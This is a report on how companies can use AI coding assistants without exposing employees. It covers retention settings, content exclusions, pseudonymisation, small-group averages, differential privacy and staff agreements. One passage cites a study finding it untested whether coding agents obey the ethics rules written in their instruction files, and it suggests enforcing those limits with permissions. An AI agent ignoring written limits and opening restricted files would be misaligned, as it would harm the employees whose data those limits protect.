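| EU: AI Act, emotions | Don't use AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data | Don't sell such systems for use at work | In force since February 2025 |
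| EU: AI Act, evaluation of workers | Inform staff, oversee the system, keep logs | Manage risks, document and register the system | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Germany | Get the works council's agreement before introducing a tool that can monitor staff | No direct duty, but customers may need reports they can restrict | In force where a council exists |
| United Kingdom | Justify and explain monitoring, assess high risks, offer human review of automated decisions | Much the same duties as under the GDPR | In force |
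| United States: federal law | Stay out of private accounts; don't discriminate or target protected activity | Keep promises to customers | In force |
| New York, Connecticut, Delaware | Give written or electronic notice of monitoring | No specific duty | In force |
| California: privacy act | Answer employees' requests, assess the risks of performance scoring, give notice of automated decisions | Follow contract limits and help customers comply | Requests and new risk assessments now; automated decisions from 1 January 2027 |
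| California: AB 1883 | Don't use AI surveillance to infer emotions or collect neural data | No direct duty | Expected from 1 January 2027 |
| California: SB 947 | Have a person confirm automated grounds for discipline or dismissal, and notify the employee | No direct duty, but employers will need to know what data a score used | Applies from 1 July 2027 |

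## Can a tool learn from a team without exposing its members?

Most of these laws restrict what an employer may do with records about its staff. A company can also set up its tools to keep fewer such records, or to let fewer people read them. An assistant can pass on the lesson of Ana's rounding error without her name, so some lessons can be separated from the people who prompted them. But each safeguard keeps data only from particular people, and a measure that stops a vendor from reading Ana's prompts may still let her manager read them.

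### Keeping prompts from the vendor

A company that runs the model on its own machines sends no prompts to a vendor, so no vendor can store or train on them. However, the company has to buy and maintain the hardware, and it can use only models whose makers let customers run them.

Local processing doesn't protect developers from their employer, whose administrators control the machines and can log every prompt. Developers also need a rule against using the tool to monitor them. Universität Rostock (2025), for example, runs GitLab on its own servers, passes no user data to third parties, and expressly forbids anyone to use the service to monitor people's behaviour or performance.

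A company that uses a vendor's model can ask for zero data retention, under which the vendor deletes the prompt and the reply after answering. Anthropic offers this for Claude Code on its Enterprise plan, but only to accounts it approves, and zero retention disables features that need stored conversations. It doesn't cover a developer who signs in with a personal account, although the company can force staff to use the company account. If Anthropic flags a session for breaking its rules, it may keep the text for up to two years. A court order can also override a promise of deletion, as happened to OpenAI.

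Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds an exception for customers who use Claude Code through API keys. If the customer has switched on metrics logging, the company may keep usage statistics. Anthropic could then still know how often a developer asked questions, even though it would not keep the questions themselves.

A customer can also lose zero retention by choosing a more capable model. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts to its most capable models for 30 days to support its safety work. Less than three months later, Anthropic changed the rule under pressure from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Keeping prompts for 30 days remains the default, but eligible organisations can now have the safety data sent to their own storage.

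Zero retention does protect developers from their employer in one respect. Anthropic gives companies a compliance service for retrieving records of their staff's use. The service captures transcripts of Claude Code sessions that run on developers' own computers and keeps them for six years unless the company has set another period. It doesn't capture those sessions when zero retention is in effect. The employer could still collect prompts with its own software.

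### Leaving out files and channels

Administrators on Copilot's business plans can exclude files from Copilot. According to GitHub, Copilot then doesn't make inline suggestions in those files, use them to answer questions or review them, so programmers lose its help with that code.

The block has several gaps. The editor may still pass Copilot information about an excluded file indirectly, such as the definitions that appear when a programmer hovers over a name. Exclusions don't apply to symbolic links, which are shortcuts to files stored elsewhere, or to repositories on remote file systems. GitHub's documentation also lists exclusions as unsupported in the Edit and Agent modes of Copilot Chat in VS Code and other editors. In September 2026, GitHub extended the block to the Copilot app and the command-line tool (*Content exclusions generally available in Copilot app and CLI*, 2026).

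Many teams rely on written instructions instead. *Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) examined 40,079 files that tell coding agents how to behave in public repositories and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them. Privacy and security was one of the four most common subjects. Nobody has tested whether agents follow these statements, so Gao and colleagues suggest enforcing specific limits through permission settings and hooks. Denying an agent's account access to the personnel folder, for example, is much stronger protection than telling the agent not to open it.

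Team chat is the most personal of these records, so excluding it probably protects people more than excluding any file. Without chat, the assistant misses the reasons behind some decisions. A team can recover most of them by recording each decision and its reasons in the ticket and letting the assistant read only tickets. The assistant can still read chat if someone attaches a thread.

### Removing names before indexing

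A company can delete the author fields from a repository before it builds an index or trains a model. This makes the assistant little less useful, since the names are still in Git, and a leaked copy contains fewer names. Savenkov's firm uses a model to find names in comments and messages, but the model scores about 90% on a standard accuracy measure, so it makes a fair number of errors.

Some projects need to link each person's commits, so they replace names with codes. Savenkov's firm computes a 12-character code from each name and a secret value called a salt. *Evolving Collaboration, Dependencies, and Use in the Rust Open Source Software Ecosystem* (2022) describes a public dataset that uses a similar method, dropping developers' names and hashing their email addresses and logins with a random salt. Without a salt, anyone could hash a list of known addresses and look for matches.

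Replacing names with codes protects developers reasonably well against a stranger who has only the coded data, but poorly against colleagues who have the original repository. Suppose a report lists "developer 4f2a" with a pull request opened at 23:10 on a Tuesday. Anyone who can open the repository can find the pull request from that minute and see that it is Ana's. That match also links her to everything else recorded under the code, including figures that were never in Git, such as how many prompts she sent.

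The company could assign new codes every month, which would limit each match to one month but make it impossible to follow a trend. It could also make the times less precise and remove commit identifiers and file names. Each change makes matching harder and the data less useful.

Using several email addresses doesn't keep a developer's records apart either. *A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (2026) groups 106.8 million author strings (the names and addresses attached to commits) from 5.87 billion commits into 62.7 million developer identities. Vidoni and Díaz Ferreyra point out that most anonymisation techniques don't account for outliers, which leaves unusual people especially exposed. If only one person on a team works in Portuguese or commits at five in the morning, replacing their name with a code won't hide them from colleagues. Style can also identify an author, and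 Savenkov's firm doesn't alter it, relying instead on a contract that forbids users to re-identify anyone.

### Deleting records early

Short retention limits how far back anyone can look. If a company deletes prompts after a week, a manager who becomes suspicious of a developer in June can't read what she asked the tool in March. But investigators who discover a break-in two months late may also find nothing, and a developer may lose records that would have defended her. Universität Leipzig has an agreement with its staff representatives that forbids storing personal data just in case it proves useful.

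Deletion works for prompts, telemetry and the memories that GitHub removes after 28 days without use, but hardly for commits, which stay in the repository's history. DESY, a German physics research centre, warns GitLab users in its *Conditions of use* that the data is also in backups and in copies on other users' computers. Universität Rostock deletes a GitLab account 60 days after its owner loses access to the university's systems, but the person's name, email address and commit times stay in other people's projects, where the university generally can't remove them.

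A deletion date also fails if someone exports the data first. A usage report saved as a spreadsheet doesn't expire when the original does.

### Separating help from measurement

The most useful design decision is probably to keep the system that helps developers apart from the one that managers can query. A company could divide its records like this:

| Purpose | What the system holds | Who can query it |
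|---|---|---|
| Helping developers | Code, project rules and the lines that support them, without authors | The assistant, and programmers who can already open the repository |
| Security and billing | Accounts, times and costs, with prompts only if an investigation needs them | A few named staff, who must record a reason |
| Planning | Monthly figures for large groups, without user identifiers | Managers |

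Ana's manager could then learn that the department's AI costs had doubled, but would have to ask the billing staff whether one account was responsible. That takes longer, and the company has to maintain three sets of permissions.

The separation fails if the systems share usernames and one administrator can open them all. GitHub's products make it easy to join such data, and its *Team-level Copilot usage metrics now available via API* explains step by step how to build team figures from the per-user reports. To create a real barrier, a company would have to calculate those figures in a system managers can't access and give managers only the totals. Even then, a permissions mistake can expose the data, as when Meta left recordings of its employees open to the whole company.

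Microsoft's Viva Insights, which analyses email, meetings and chat to describe how people work, partly separates individual data from team data. Microsoft states that only the employee can see the personal part, unless she shares it, while managers get figures for teams. Analysts can also work with data that has one row per person. According to Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings*, the behavioural figures in those rows never carry names, and employees can opt out of appearing there if the company allows it. But the opt-out doesn't cover Copilot usage, which stays in the rows.

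### Why averages expose people in small teams

Two team averages can reveal one person's activity if the groups differ only by that person. Suppose a manager has two reports on the same month. In the first, six people average 20 merged pull requests, for a total of 120. In the second, the five without Ana average 18, for a total of 90, so Ana merged 30.

A common protection is a minimum group size, below which the software shows nothing. Viva Insights requires at least five people, and both reports in the example would meet that minimum. Overlapping groups make the subtraction easier. GitHub counts a person's activity in every team they belong to, so two teams that differ by one member can expose that member's activity.

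Rounding offers limited protection. If the reports rounded averages to whole numbers, the first total could lie between 117 and 123 and the second between 87.5 and 92.5. The manager could still work out that Ana merged between 25 and 35 pull requests, well above her colleagues' average. Refusing any report that overlaps with an earlier one is safer, but the software then has to keep a record of every report, and managers lose comparisons they may legitimately want. Groups also change when someone joins or goes on leave.

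Vendors and administrators can change the minimum group size. A Microsoft employee who posts as Jake_Caddes explained in a company forum that manager reports needed at least ten people to protect privacy, because managers see data from their own staff. Reports on the whole organisation needed five. In April 2024, Microsoft lowered the threshold for some figures in its Copilot Dashboard and removed it for company-wide ones (Microsoft, 2024). Removing the company-wide threshold is harmless in a large company, but in a firm of six, the company-wide average covers a group no larger than a team.

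### Adding noise to the figures

Differential privacy protects against subtraction by adding enough random noise that one person's data barely changes the result. A privacy parameter, ε (epsilon), sets the limit. Replacing one person's data can multiply the probability of any published result by at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy but needs more noise.

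Consider an average of scores from 0 to 100. Changing one person's score can move the average by at most 100 divided by the number of people, n. The usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical and peaks sharply at zero. Its standard deviation, a measure of its typical size, is √2 × 100 / (n × ε). With ε at 1, this gives:

| People in the average | Most that one person can move it | Standard deviation of the noise |
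|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.5 points | 17.7 points |
| 80 | 1.25 points | 1.8 points |
| 800 | 0.125 points | 0.18 points |

For a company of 800, the noise is too small to matter. For a team of eight, the published average would be wrong by more than 10 points about 45% of the time, so a manager who saw it rise from 60 to 70 couldn't tell whether the team or the noise had changed. Raising ε to 10 would cut the noise for eight people to 1.8 points, but the factor would rise from 2.7 to about 22,000, leaving almost no privacy guarantee.

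Monthly reports make the problem worse because each one reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. To keep the year's total at 1, the company would need 12 times as much noise each month. That is about 2 points for 800 people, which is tolerable, but 212 points for eight, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 100. Counts such as merged pull requests also need a cap per person, since the noise depends on the most one person could contribute.

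Therefore, no setting can make a manager's dashboard for eight people both accurate and strongly private. A company can publish noisy figures for large departments and let a small team see its own exact figures without passing them on.

Microsoft claims that differential privacy makes it "impossible" to discern any individual's activity in its manager reports. The method can't support a claim that strong, because any useful result still depends slightly on each person. Microsoft's description of an earlier version of the product mentioned "slight variations" in the data but gave no value for ε. For a ten-person average of a 100-point score, an ε of 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 14 points, so slight noise would give weak protection.

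#### Training with noise

Developers can use the same idea when fine-tuning a model. At each step, the software calculates how each training example would change the model, limits the size of each change, averages the changes and adds noise before updating the model, so that no single example can have much influence.

Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, fine-tuned a completion model with 4 billion parameters on internal code at JetBrains, once in the ordinary way and once with noise added to protect privacy. They then tried to tell which pieces of code each version had trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 0.901 against the ordinary version and 0.606 against the one trained with noise. Another language model rated the quality of the completions at 0.676 before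 fine-tuning, 0.753 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.730 after fine-tuning with noise, so the private version kept about 70% of the improvement.

These results are encouraging, but the formal guarantee is weak. The final ε was about 30, which allows probabilities to change by a factor of about ten trillion, so the evidence of protection comes from the failed attack rather than the guarantee. The private model also trained on 80,000 examples and the ordinary one on 8 million, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the noise. The guarantee also covers only one training example at a time, so a developer who wrote hundreds of them gets far less protection than someone who wrote only one.

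*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports more trouble with differential privacy, which reduced leaks of personal information more strongly in some cases but was unstable, very sensitive to its settings and likely to make the model worse. A company would need to try to extract personal information from its own model before trusting the protection.

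### Rules, logs and agreements

Technical barriers depend on people who can change them, so a company also needs rules for those people.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written ban on use in appraisal | Open use of scores in reviews and dismissals | Managers can't use a figure even when it would help a developer | A manager who has seen the figure acts on it and gives another reason |
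| Log of who looked | Casual curiosity about colleagues | Someone independent has to read the log | A downloaded file leaves no trace when people pass it around |
| Developers' access to their own figures | Errors that nobody notices | Staff time to answer questions and correct mistakes | A manager asks to see a developer's private figures |
| Joint agreement with staff | New monitoring that arrives with an update | Slower adoption of new features | The employer ignores it, or the workplace has no staff representatives |
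| Independent audit | Promises that nobody checks | Money, and access for another outsider | The auditor checks the vendor's security and not what managers do |

Universität Passau's *Rahmen-Dienstvereinbarung zur Planung, Einführung und Anwendung von Systemen der Informationstechnologie*, a general IT agreement between the German university and its staff council, forbids the university to use data to observe, assess, measure or compare employees. It makes exceptions if the council consents, another agreement allows it, or the university needs the data to uncover a crime or a serious breach of duty and has no other suitable means.

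Before any such search, the university must give the council its documented grounds. The council then has 24 hours to demand to take part. If the university breaks these rules, it may not use what it found and must reverse any measure it took against an employee on that basis. This penalty removes much of the reason to look. The agreement also requires that when a system update affects the council's rights, the university switch off the new function or leave it unused until the two sides finish negotiating.

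Universitätsmedizin Göttingen, a university hospital, has a similar ban and also restricts what it may do with data gathered in breach of the agreement. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2019), a foundation close to the German trade unions, published a private-sector example, a corporate group's agreement under which IT systems are generally not meant for monitoring staff.

Evidence on whether employers keep these promises is scarce, and in the best-documented case the employer did not. In the Workday dispute, the company transferred more data than its works agreement allowed, as Bird & Bird's *Germany* explains. The agreement didn't prevent the transfer, although it probably made it easier for the employee to show that the company had sent too much. He asked for €3,000, according to heise online's *Too much data in the cloud*, and got €200. The judgment, Bundesarbeitsgericht's *8 AZR 209/21*, also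 left him with 14/15 of the costs of the two appeals. The company had planned the switch to Workday in 2017, and the case ended in 2025. Few employees would go through that for €200, so an agreement that cancels the employer's gain, like Passau's, is probably a better deterrent than a claim for damages.

Staff representatives can also agree to too much. According to CMS's *EuGH*, the EU's Court of Justice wanted to rule out compromises that weaken data protection for economy or simplicity in its Workday ruling. The risk of such compromises is one reason for an outside audit. AL-Maamari found that business customers can typically get a vendor's security certificates, but these cover the vendor rather than the employer. To check whether an employer had kept to a ban on using the tool in appraisals, an auditor would have to compare the log of who opened individual reports with the dates of reviews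 and dismissals.

### Risks that no design removes

A manager who can open the repository can rank its authors without an AI tool, because Git's built-in shortlog command counts commits by author in seconds. A company could hide names from managers, but many managers also write or review code, and the team still needs the names. The only protection left is a ban on such rankings, with penalties for breaking it.

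Colleagues can also identify each other using knowledge that no software stores. If only Ana works on invoices, they can tell that a memory note about rounding invoices once relates to her, even without her name. Vaguer notes would protect her a little but would be less useful to everyone else.

Adding noise to data or reporting only averages doesn't protect a group from harm caused by accurate facts about it. If a report correctly shows that a department of 80 people is slow, all its members may suffer, including the fast ones, even though nobody has learned any individual's score.

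Finally, a company that keeps names out of its index this year could add them under a new director, because the commits will still contain them. Deleting the logs, prompts and scores before then at least limits what the new director can look up.
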